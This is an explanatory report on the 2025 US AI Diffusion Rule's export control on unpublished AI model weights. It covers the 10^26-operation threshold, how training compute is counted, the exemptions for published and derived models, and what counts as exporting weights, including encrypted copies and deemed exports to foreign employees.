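# Export controls on closed AI model weights in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

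## How US export controls work and how they came to cover model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, was the first US regulation to place AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under export control. BIS is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items: goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Under the rule, exporters needed a licence to send the unpublished weights of a very large model, one trained with at least 10^26 operations (arithmetic steps), out of the United States, unless they met the conditions of an exception.

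BIS issued the rule in the last week of the Biden administration. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS never enforced the control on weights, so there are no enforcement cases to study, but the rule sets out in detail what counts as exporting model weights, who may hold them and how holders must guard them.

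### What weights are and why a copy is valuable

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of arithmetic operations on whatever the user enters and returns text, images or analysis. In its preamble to the rule, BIS describes how developers make one. Engineers design the architecture, which fixes the operations and their arrangement, and write it as code. At this point the program runs, but its output is largely meaningless. To train it, they feed it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm repeatedly evaluates the outputs and adjusts numerical parameters so that later outputs improve. The parameters are called "weights" because each one makes the result of some operation count for more or less.

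A simple example is a program that estimates the price of a house as *a* × floor area + *b* × number of rooms. The formula is the architecture, *a* and *b* are the weights, and training is the search for values of *a* and *b* that fit a list of past sales. Someone who has the formula without the two numbers can't price a house. Large models also consist of an architecture and weights, but they have vastly more weights. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper that has not been peer reviewed. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive.

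BIS notes that developers often publicly document their models' architectures and supporting code, and that a rival can often reverse-engineer the rest with much less effort than it takes to train a new set of weights. A rival can't easily reproduce the training run, however. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which would multiply it by about 8 to 43 over three years. They also report that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running such systems.

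Anyone who gets a copy of the weights avoids the expense of training the model. They still need chips to run it, but they don't need the training cluster or the training data, and they can train the model further for their own purposes. The developer still has the original and may not notice the copying. BIS stressed that a thief can duplicate stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world at once, which nobody can do with a stolen rack of chips. A copy loses value as developers release better models, so it is worth most soon after training. This fits BIS's view that the risk of theft may be most acute for the largest and most advanced current models.

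People can use a model without having its weights. A person who types questions into a chatbot, or a company that connects its own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), receives only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The rule placed no new restriction on either kind of access. BIS counted this as an advantage, because controlling where the weights are held could leave customers around the world free to use the model.

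### How the export regulations work

The authority for these controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Act works. The Act authorises the President to regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy, and directs him to do so primarily through the Commerce Department. Commerce may keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them, and investigate and punish violations. But the Act also calls for controls that concentrate on core technologies capable of posing a serious threat, for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and for continuous evaluation of how controls affect US technological leadership. A control that drove customers to foreign suppliers could therefore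 conflict with the Act's goals.

BIS exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter has to work through them in roughly the following order.

1. *Is the item subject to the EAR at all?* Items in the United States generally are, and so are many US-made items abroad. Under the foreign direct product rules, the EAR also reach some things that foreigners make abroad with US technology or equipment. Technology and software that someone has "published", in the sense of section 734.7, generally fall outside.
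2. *Is it on the Commerce Control List?* Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical equipment. In 4E091, the entry that the 2025 rule created for weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. So BIS classed weights with know-how such as designs and manufacturing instructions.
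3. *Does the entry require a licence for this destination?* The EAR sort countries into groups, and one chip may need a licence for one country and none for its neighbour. The requirement can also attach to a *reexport*, from one foreign country to another, and to an *in-country transfer*, where the item changes hands or changes its use within a single foreign country.
4. *Does a licence exception apply?* An exception is a standing permission. The exporter judges whether the transaction meets the conditions and, unless the exception calls for prior notice to BIS, goes ahead without asking.
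5. *If there is no exception, will BIS grant a licence?* The EAR state in advance how BIS will look at an application. Under a presumption of approval the applicant can expect a yes. Under a presumption of denial the applicant can expect a no, although BIS keeps the power to decide otherwise.

Part 744 of the EAR sets separate rules for end uses and end users. Under these rules, an exporter may need a licence because of who the customer is or what the customer plans to do, even if the destination country alone would not require one. The best-known example is the Entity List, which names particular foreign organisations.

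Very little of this system involves official inspection. Exporters classify their own goods, read the country tables and judge whether they qualify for an exception. Hardware shipments at least leave customs papers and shipping records that can be checked afterwards, but a file transfer leaves no such records unless the holder of the file creates them.

### From chips to weights, 2022 to 2025

BIS began with hardware, requiring licences from October 2022 to export advanced chips and certain equipment for making them to China. It said it wanted to keep the computing power for advanced AI from foreign military and intelligence services, because it expected them to use AI for faster military decisions, autonomous weapons systems and mass surveillance.

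BIS expanded the controls in October 2023. It adjusted the technical parameters, added more countries of concern, and required licences for exports to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country. These countries, listed in Country Group D:5 of the EAR, include China, and BIS treats Macau in the same way. In mid-2024, for example, a US firm could export a data-centre chip to a German carmaker without a licence. It needed a licence to export the same chip to a university in Shanghai, or to the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the subsidiary's parent was in China.

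To make exports easier, BIS opened its validated end user programme in October 2024 to data centres outside the arms-embargoed countries, on security conditions. Under this programme, BIS approves foreign customers in advance so that exporters need no separate licence for each shipment. Three months later, BIS used two ideas from this authorisation in the control on weights. It could vet a recipient once, and it could make permission depend on how well a building and its networks are protected. A last round of chip controls followed in December 2024 and covered high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to train and run large models.

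All these measures were based on the judgement that even small quantities of advanced chips were dangerous in a few places. The January 2025 rule added a concern about large quantities everywhere else. After studying the matter for a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, BIS concluded that any export of an advanced model, or of the means to produce one, increased the risk of theft or diversion, even when the recipient was a vetted company in an allied country. It cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries not subject to the controls, and it considered the danger even greater for model weights.

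Controls on chips and on model weights cover different ways for a rival to obtain a powerful model. Chip controls make it harder to train one, but they do not stop someone from copying a finished model out of a lawful data centre. Controlling weights would achieve little if a rival could buy the chips and train an equivalent model, so the argument for licensing weights depends on how well the chip controls work.

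### Why public weights stayed outside

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and people were already debating whether the government should restrict this before BIS drafted its rule. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the question. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that deals with telecommunications and internet policy, handled the task.

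NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the request for comment that opened the consultation that February, lists possible benefits of open weights on which the agency sought evidence. Small businesses, universities and other groups with little money could adapt a capable model using easily obtained computing power. Outsiders could examine a model within a larger system in, say, health care or criminal justice. Access to advanced AI could also become less concentrated in a few firms.

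In its 30 July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, and to build the capacity to monitor their risks so that it could act later if the evidence changed. BIS cited the report when it announced that it would not require a licence for open weights.

BIS had both a legal and a policy reason for exempting published model weights. The National Law Review explains that published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, so the EAR's export licence requirements do not apply to them. *The open weight paradox*, a forum essay critical of the exemption, quotes the policy reason from the rule, which is that BIS judged the benefits of unlicensed publication to "currently outweigh the risks". This was a judgement about the models of 2024 and early 2025, and the word "currently" left BIS free to revisit it.

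Under the exemption, a developer would need a licence to email its weights to one company in Brazil but not to post the same weights on a public website. Export law has long produced odd results like this, because it treats private know-how as something the state can still contain and public knowledge as something it cannot take back. The result is more striking for weights, because publishing them hands over the complete working product.

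### The rule in outline

The finished rule had three connected parts. For chips, BIS extended the licence requirement to every destination in the world, with exceptions for companies from the listed countries (the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom). Most other countries received a capped allowance of computing power, and BIS continued to treat arms-embargoed countries strictly. For data centres, BIS split the validated end user programme into a "universal" approval, which let a company from a listed country build in many countries, and a "national" approval, which covered one country at a time. For weights, it created ECCN 4E091, also with a worldwide licence requirement. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, shows that BIS would presume denial of licences for recipients headquartered outside the listed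 countries. Companies from listed countries could receive weights without a licence under the new License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization), which tied the storage of weights to three security paragraphs that BIS had written for validated data centres.

BIS issued all this as an interim final rule, which an agency puts into effect before collecting comments. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of the rule and 365 days for the three security paragraphs, according to the BIS web page for exporters, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies that were ready sooner could use some of the new exceptions immediately.

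The Trump administration withdrew the rule before the first of those periods ended. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* describes the complaints behind the withdrawal: chipmakers argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, Microsoft's president said that 120 nations could no longer count on American AI, and the European Commission objected to second-tier status for some of its members. These complaints were about chips and the ranking of countries, but the withdrawal also removed the control on model weights.

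Announcing the rescission did not remove the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, where GAO still found it in spring 2026. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that formally rescinds it, effective on publication three days later, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect |
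| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the rule in the Federal Register |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it |
| 15 May 2025 | Compliance due for most of the rule, including the licence requirement for weights |
| 15 January 2026 | Compliance due for security paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which cover data-centre security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel |
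| 19 November 2026 | Formal removal: scheduled publication and effective date of the rescinding rule |

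## Which models were controlled: the threshold of 10^26 operations

ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for weights, covers "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". The Bureau of Industry and Security uses three technical notes to define the terms in single quotation marks and two further notes to exclude some models from the entry.

Parameters are "any value learned during training". Engineers choose how many layers a model has and how fast training adjusts it, so neither is a parameter in this sense. The entry also doesn't cover the code or the training data.

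The threshold applies regardless of a model's size, capabilities or purpose. Models with 20 billion and 2 trillion parameters both fall under 4E091 if each took 10^26 operations to train, and so would a model that only predicted the weather if it took as many. A closed model trained on virus genomes with 10^24 operations would fall outside. This is awkward because, early in its preamble, BIS illustrates the dangers of AI with a model trained on biological sequences or chemical compounds that helps non-experts make weapons.

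### Where the number came from

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had already used the threshold of 10^26 operations. It required developers who trained a model with more operations than that to report the training run and their safety tests to the government. The order also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. ECCN 4E091 uses only the higher threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a week after the AI Diffusion Rule took effect, but the threshold in the export regulations didn't depend on the order and did not change.

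A licence requirement needs a stronger justification than a duty to report, and BIS gives two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, weights of models trained with fewer operations were already stored on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered such models too, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Second, BIS relied on a forecast by technical experts from across the government, who agreed that the next generation of models, which BIS equated with models trained on 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to threaten US national security.

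Anyone could check in January 2025 that smaller models were available. The forecast of danger is harder to assess, because BIS cites no test result that would place the danger at 10^26 operations rather than at 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26. The number is best read as a judgement about an order of magnitude.

### Counting the operations

BIS illustrates how to count operations with a one-layer network. Each of the layer's I inputs is connected to each of its O outputs, so it has N = I × O weights. To compute the outputs, the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. This takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how much each weight and each input contributed to the error. This takes twice as many operations, 4N. One training example therefore takes 6N operations, and a data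 set of D examples takes 6ND.

With three inputs and two outputs, for instance, there are 6 weights. Each example requires 12 operations in the forward pass and 24 in the backward pass, for a total of 36, so a thousand examples require 36,000. If the developer runs through them twice, the count doubles to 72,000.

In a language model, the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This gives a rule of thumb that people in the field commonly use:

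training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta published the weights of the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. It reported training the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the operation count is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25. This is a little over a third of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of this size.

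The calculation takes more care with a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many sub-networks of which only a few process each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation should use only the active parameters, because the entry counts arithmetic and a sub-network that doesn't run performs none. This gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, whereas using all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25. The lower figure is a thirtieth of the threshold and less than a tenth of the figure for Llama, although DeepSeek reported that its model did better than other open models.

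For real models, 6ND is an approximation. Language models also compare the tokens of a text with one another, which takes arithmetic that grows with the length of the text and isn't reflected in the number of parameters. BIS wants all the steps counted, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations", so a developer whose rough estimate came to 9.7 × 10^25 would have to calculate the total more precisely. The quoted phrase also suggests that neither calculations repeated only to save memory nor hours when the chips sit idle count. The note doesn't distinguish between operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

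When BIS wrote the rule, it said that no open-weight model was known to have passed the threshold, but it did not say outright whether any closed model had. It called models of this scale the "next generation", so it evidently expected the control to start with models that companies had yet to release. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing goes into AI models, later put both Grok 3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February and July 2025, at roughly 4 to 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI's own count might differ, but Epoch's estimates would have to be about four times too high for either model to fall below the threshold. Had BIS enforced the rule, xAI would have needed a licence or an exception from 15 May 2025 to keep the unpublished weights of Grok 3 on a server abroad.

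### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

After a model's first long training run, called pre-training, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. BIS counts these operations too, so a model that starts below the threshold can later reach it. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, stores it in a data centre in São Paulo and updates it every month with another 10^24. The fourth update brings the total to 10^26. From then on, the company needs a licence or an exception to send updated weights to that data centre, even though it already holds the previous version.

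Collecting and curating training data doesn't count toward the threshold. This exclusion would have left a large gap without a special rule for synthetic data, meaning text or other material that one model generates to train another. A developer can train a smaller "student" model on the output of a very large "teacher", and the student may pick up much of the teacher's ability in a short training run. If only that run counted, a company could freely export a student that had much of the teacher's ability.

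BIS's third technical note covers models (students) trained on data generated by another model (the teacher). If more than ten per cent of the student's training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single teacher, the developer adds the operations used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights are also unpublished, the developer adds all the operations used to train the teacher as well.

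Consider a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, and a teacher with 300 billion parameters trained with 9 × 10^25. Neither reaches 10^26 by itself. The teacher writes 10 trillion tokens for the student. Generating text needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so this takes 2 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 0.6 × 10^25 operations. The outcome for the student then depends on details that have little to do with how capable it is:

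| Teacher's text in the student's training | Operations to count (× 10^25) | At or above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent, unpublished; teacher's weights closed | 2.0 + 0.6 + 9.0 = 11.6 | Yes |
| 30 per cent, unpublished; teacher's weights published | 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 | No |
| 30 per cent, but the developer has published the text | 2.0 | No |
| 8 per cent, unpublished; teacher's weights closed | 2.0 | No |

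A developer can't avoid the threshold simply by using several models to generate training data. If several closed models together supply the data for more than ten per cent of the training, the developer adds the training operations of the one that took the most operations to train. Different checkpoints (saved stages of training) and fine-tuned versions of a model count as one model. BIS also rules out double counting, so if model A generated data for B and C, and both of these generated data for D, A's training operations count only once towards D's total.

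The note works best when the same company owns both models. A company that buys synthetic text from a competitor through an API has no way of knowing how many operations went into the competitor's closed model. It may know that it has passed the ten per cent mark but be unable to calculate the total.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and further training makes the better attempts more likely. That training plainly counts towards the threshold, but it is less clear whether the operations used to write the attempts do. They could be read as part of "all steps" of the later training or as the collection of data. The note on synthetic data settles the question only if training on the attempts takes up more than ten per cent of the total. In that case the model is its own teacher, and BIS wants the operations used to generate the attempts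 included.

Counting the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning can put it over the threshold. For example, a model with 200 billion parameters might use 8.5 × 10^25 operations in pre-training. It then generates 25 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 10^25 operations, and its developer trains it on the best 5 trillion, which takes another 0.6 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning makes up less than seven per cent of the training, so the synthetic-data note doesn't apply. The total is 9.1 × 10^25 operations without the attempts, so the model can be exported freely, but counting them raises the total to 1.01 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

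### Published weights and models built on them

The first of the two further notes exempts published weights. BIS treats "open-weight" and "published" as synonyms. It doesn't discuss weights, such as those of the Llama models, that anyone can download after accepting a licence with conditions, so exporters had to judge for themselves when such conditions counted as a restriction on redistribution.

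The same note protects people who train a published model further without publishing the result, such as a hospital group that fine-tunes an open model on its own records. BIS recognised that users may need to do this for beneficial purposes, but it limited the additional training. The preamble gives the limit as 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher, while the entry gives it as 2.5 × 10^25 or 25 per cent. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary for exporters, correctly uses the entry's figure, since the entry is the text that went into the regulations.

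The 25 per cent is most naturally read as a share of the derived model's total training operations. The entry refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", and of its two notes with that number, technical note 2 is the one that defines operations, as everything from pre-training to the last fine-tuning. Perkins Coie reads the percentage the same way. The rule's guidelines for data centres, which AGORA reproduces, give this reading some further support. They allow a validated end user to fine-tune a controlled model outside the listed countries with up to 25 per cent of the training operations "of the original AI model", which suggests that BIS would have used similar wording in the entry if it had meant the original model.

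On this reading the fixed limit never decides a case. A derived model has to reach 10^26 operations in total before 4E091 can apply to it at all, and 25 per cent of any total from 10^26 upwards is at least 2.5 × 10^25. The percentage is therefore always the higher of the two limits, or equal to the other. In effect, a closed model built on a published one needs a licence if it meets two conditions:

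- the original and additional training together come to 10^26 operations or more, and
- the additional training makes up more than a quarter of that total.

A company could add 6 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B, more than Meta used to train it, and keep the total just under 10^26. The allowance is greater for larger published models. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could add up to 10^26 of its own, keep the weights secret and export them without a licence. BIS had described the exemption as one for "a relatively small amount" of additional training. The addition in this example is relatively small as a proportion, but it is as large as the training run that would bring a model built from scratch under control.

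If the 25 per cent referred to the original model instead, the fixed limit and the discrepancy between the preamble and the entry would both matter for published models trained with between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to a published model trained with 8 × 10^25 would be within the limit in the entry but over the limit in the preamble.

### The exclusion that could move

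BIS also wanted to exempt closed models that were, in the words of the preamble, "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". It reasoned that if everyone can download a better model, nobody has a reason to steal a worse one, and a licence requirement would only burden the company that made the closed model.

The entry, however, compares operations. To apply it, an exporter has to:

1. find the most advanced published model, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do);
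2. estimate how many operations someone would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods; and
3. compare this number, which we can call M, with the number of operations that went into the closed model.

4E091 does not cover a closed model trained with fewer than M operations. It also does not cover any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold is 10^26 or M, whichever is higher.

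Ranking models by training operations can give the opposite result from ranking them by power. Suppose that M is 2 × 10^26. One company has a very efficient training method, which it keeps secret, and uses 1.5 × 10^26 operations to produce a closed model far more powerful than any open one. It can export the weights without a licence. Another company trains inefficiently and uses 2.5 × 10^26 operations to produce a closed model less powerful than the best open one. It needs a licence, although by BIS's own reasoning nobody would have a reason to steal the model.

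The number of operations in step 2 also depends on the training method. This could be the method the open model's developer used, the one the exporter used, or the best published one. BIS chose the best published method in the note to the entry. In the text archived by AGORA, the licensing policy and the section on classification requests also describe the exclusion, but they refer only to the number of operations needed and don't specify a method.

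DeepSeek published a description of how it trained DeepSeek-V3 along with the weights, so we know that about 3.3 × 10^24 operations are enough to train a model this capable. If V3 is the best published model, M can't be higher than that, and the working threshold stays at 10^26. A closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and scored worse than V3 would still need a licence, even though anyone in the world could download V3. An efficient open model like V3 makes it pointless to control weaker closed models, yet it also leaves the exclusion with no effect.

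This was close to the situation in January 2025. If no open model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, M could hardly exceed 10^26, and the exclusion exempted nobody on the day the rule took effect. In theory, M could still exceed 10^26 if a developer published a model's weights but kept its training method secret. If the developer needed only 8 × 10^25 operations, but outsiders using published methods would need 2 × 10^26 to match the model, M would be 2 × 10^26, and closed models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 would become free to export.

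To give exporters certainty, BIS added that M "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so M can only go up. Without this sentence, a company could lawfully send its weights to a customer in Brazil and find a year later that it needed a licence for the next copy because a university had since published a better algorithm.

*The open weight paradox* describes the result as a ratchet, with the exemption covering more and more closed models as open models improve. The exemption does move in that direction, but better open models don't always widen it. It widens only when the operations needed to train the best open model with a fixed set of methods grow faster than the efficiency of published methods. Suppose next year's best open model would take four times as many operations as this year's if developers trained both with today's methods. If published methods become twice as efficient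 over the year, the number needed doubles and the exemption widens. If they become five times as efficient, the number needed falls, M stays where it was, and no more closed models become exempt.

BIS also names no benchmarks and no weights for combining them. The entry calls for an "aggregate", while the section on classification requests calls for an "average". An average is one kind of aggregate, so the two passages don't contradict each other, but other kinds can rank models differently. For example, if one open model scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tests and another scores 72 on all three, the second has the higher average, 72 against 70, but the first scores higher on two of the three tests. If it takes 2 × 10^26 operations to match the first model and 5 × 10^25 to match the second, the choice of formula determines whether the working threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 or stays at 10^26.

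BIS allowed companies to classify their own models under this exclusion only by relying on its guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, "should such opinions have been published". Otherwise they had to send BIS a classification request. An official body would therefore have had to set a value for M, or at least decide case by case whether a model was below it, and M is an estimate of what it would take to do something that perhaps nobody has done.

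### Training compute as a proxy for capability

All these definitions are based on the assumption that training compute, the number of operations used in training, is a useful indicator of how dangerous a model could be. BIS calls training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the amount of compute. Researchers disagree about whether extra parameters or extra data help more, but BIS finds a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture".

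Much of the argument is about that last condition, which holds when one developer scales up one design. But the control applied to models from different companies and years, whose architectures and training methods differ. BIS acknowledges the problem elsewhere in the preamble, explaining that closed models were ahead of open ones partly because their developers had private algorithms that produced more capability from the same compute. A single compute threshold treats those developers the same as their less efficient competitors.

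Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less effective over time. If the number of operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a company could match a 10^26 model of 2025 with 1.25 × 10^25 operations in 2028, well below the threshold. BIS had no automatic way to lower the threshold in response, because the only variable, M, could only rise.

The largest training runs also keep growing. BIS says that leading developers increase the scale of their largest models by several multiples each year. If a developer whose largest model matched Llama 3.1 405B quadrupled that scale each year, it would pass 10^26 operations in under nine months, and after three years its largest model would take about 2.4 × 10^27. A model trained with 10^26 operations would then have taken about 1/24 as many as the developer's largest, but would still need a licence. BIS wanted to control only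 frontier models because it thought that controls on models behind the frontier would be ineffective. A fixed threshold will cover models further and further behind the frontier unless someone raises it, and it could at the same time be too high to catch smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

Training compute has also become a weaker proxy for capability because developers have changed how they improve their models. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was the stronger model. According to Epoch, OpenAI gained more from reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training than it would have from a larger pre-training run. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether the two models fell on different sides of 10^26.

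The threshold does not count the computation used to run a model. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and users can run them several times and keep the best result, so the same weights can do more with more chips. Someone who stole a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations might get better answers from it than an ordinary user gets from a controlled model. This objection is weaker here than it would be against a law about AI services, because the thief would still need to find chips, which BIS controlled separately.

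The best argument for counting operations is that developers know months ahead whether the finished weights will need a licence, because, as BIS notes, they set a "compute budget" before they begin training. They can plan their data centres and contracts accordingly. Testers can run benchmarks only once a model exists, and the scores depend on how skilfully they use it. The threshold also spares nearly everyone who works on AI. BIS says that training on this scale takes thousands of advanced chips over several months, which a university group or a start-up with a few dozen chips could not come close to. It is less clear whether anyone outside the company could verify the count.

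Training compute can be measured, but synthetic data and reinforcement learning can make it unclear which operations count toward the threshold. This ambiguity affects developers close to 10^26 operations. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26 has no real doubt that it will exceed the threshold. In this respect, the threshold provides the predictability called for in the Export Control Reform Act.

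The rule let BIS review harmless models that exceeded the threshold, but usually not dangerous models that fell below it. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold had to use an exception or apply for a licence, and BIS could consider the model's actual performance when reviewing the application. This took time and money, and applications involving buyers headquartered outside the listed countries faced a presumption of denial. A dangerous model below the threshold required no application, so BIS would not review it unless the customer or intended use triggered one of the separate rules in part 744. BIS said that it would consider better measures as they became available. Under the rule as it stood, benchmarks could help remove a closed model from the control, but no test result could bring in a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

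## What counted as exporting weights, and whose weights were covered

A developer whose model came under ECCN 4E091 could keep the weights on its own servers in the United States, run the model and sell access to it without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The licence requirement, in section 742.6(a)(13) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), applied to export, reexport and in-country transfer. BIS did not define these terms specifically for weights, so exporters had to use the general definitions in Part 734 of the EAR.

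### When a copied file counts as exported

An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. These definitions are easy to apply to a crate of chips because it can only be in one place at a time.

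A company that uploads weights from Virginia to a server in São Paulo has exported them, even though the original file is still in Virginia. An engineer who flies to São Paulo with the weights on a hard drive has also exported them. If the São Paulo office then sends a copy to Santiago, that is a reexport, because items of US origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they are. Sending a file from Virginia to São Paulo through a server in Panama is an export to Brazil, because only the destination matters.

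An in-country transfer happens when the end user or end use changes, even if the file stays on the same disk. Suppose a company holds controlled weights in its São Paulo data centre. Making ten more copies there for the same service is not a transfer, because the user and the use are the same. If the company instead gives another Brazilian company control of the existing copy, the end user has changed, and it needs a licence or an exception. The same applies if the company keeps control of the file but switches from using it for medical research to using it for a navy's work, because the end use has changed.

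Sending someone the file is only one way of letting them benefit from it. BIS treated four acts quite differently:

| Act | Treatment under the 2025 rule | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights abroad | An export, which needs a licence or an exception | Section 742.6(a)(13) |
| Letting a foreign employee see the weights | A deemed export, with no licence needed for permanent employees of companies from listed countries | Section 742.6(a)(13) |
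| Letting a customer query the model | No new restriction | Supplement no. 10 to part 748, paragraph 7 |
| Training a model for a foreign customer on rented computers | No licence for the computing itself, but the provider should ask whether the customer will export the weights | Red flag 28 |

### Encrypted copies

Since 2016 the EAR have contained a carve-out for encrypted data, in section 734.18(a)(5). Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if four conditions hold:

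1. the data is unclassified;
2. the owner has secured it with end-to-end encryption;
3. the encryption meets a US government standard known as FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective; and
4. the owner does not intentionally store the data in an arms-embargoed country.

Here, end-to-end encryption means that the data stays encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt it. The sender and the recipient can be the same person.

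BIS didn't mention this carve-out when it created the control on weights, but the carve-out covered them because it applies to "technology", the class in which BIS had put weights. A US developer could store an encrypted backup in Brazil and keep the key in Virginia without exporting anything. A Brazilian technician who could copy the encrypted file would not have received the weights, because section 734.18(c) excludes access to encrypted data. A backup in Shanghai would fail the fourth condition, but a file that only passed through China on the internet would not, since BIS does not regard data in transit as stored.

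This fits the purpose of the control, because a thief who takes the encrypted file has a few terabytes of data that are unreadable without the key. The key therefore needs protecting, and with a common encryption method it is only 32 bytes long. Under section 734.19, anyone who hands over a key, knowing that this will release technology without the required authorisation, needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself.

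The carve-out is of little use to a company that wants to run its model abroad, because the chips need the decrypted weights. If the data centre's owner holds the key, a third party can decrypt the file and the second condition is not met. The case is harder if a US company sends encrypted weights to its own building in São Paulo and decrypts them there. The company could argue that sender and recipient were the same and that nobody else ever had the key. But the carve-out covers the storage of "secured" technology, and the weights are no longer secured once decrypted. BIS would also be unlikely to accept the argument because it would have let US companies avoid the storage conditions that BIS had just written for weights abroad.

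### Foreign employees

Under the EAR, a person can export technology without sending it out of the country. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States is a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For an Iranian-born engineer who is now a Canadian citizen, that country is Canada. US citizens and green card holders are not foreign persons, so this rule doesn't apply to them. A *deemed reexport* is the equivalent abroad, for example when a German company shows the technology to an Indian employee in Munich.

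BIS's decision to class weights as technology affected whether sharing them with foreigners inside the United States counted as a deemed export. For software, the definition of a deemed export includes source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which machines run. Weights are more like object code, since nobody can read them. If BIS had classed them as object code, a US laboratory could have given them to any foreigner in its California office without exporting them.

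A release takes place through "visual or other inspection" that reveals the technology, or through an oral or written exchange. It isn't obvious how this applies to weights. A person who looks at a screen full of weights learns nothing, while a researcher who copies the whole file to her own machine has clearly received it. A less clear case is a researcher who can open the file but only runs experiments on the model and gets back measurements. The definition refers to inspection and exchange, not the ability to open a file, which suggests that she has received nothing until she opens it. However, a laboratory can't easily watch what hundreds of researchers do with their permissions, so the safe course would be to treat permission to read the file as a release.

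AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, and requiring a licence for each of them would have been a serious burden. BIS therefore used section 742.6(a)(13) to exempt deemed exports and deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country. The exemption depends on the employer's home country, not the employee's nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a US laboratory could work with the weights without a licence.

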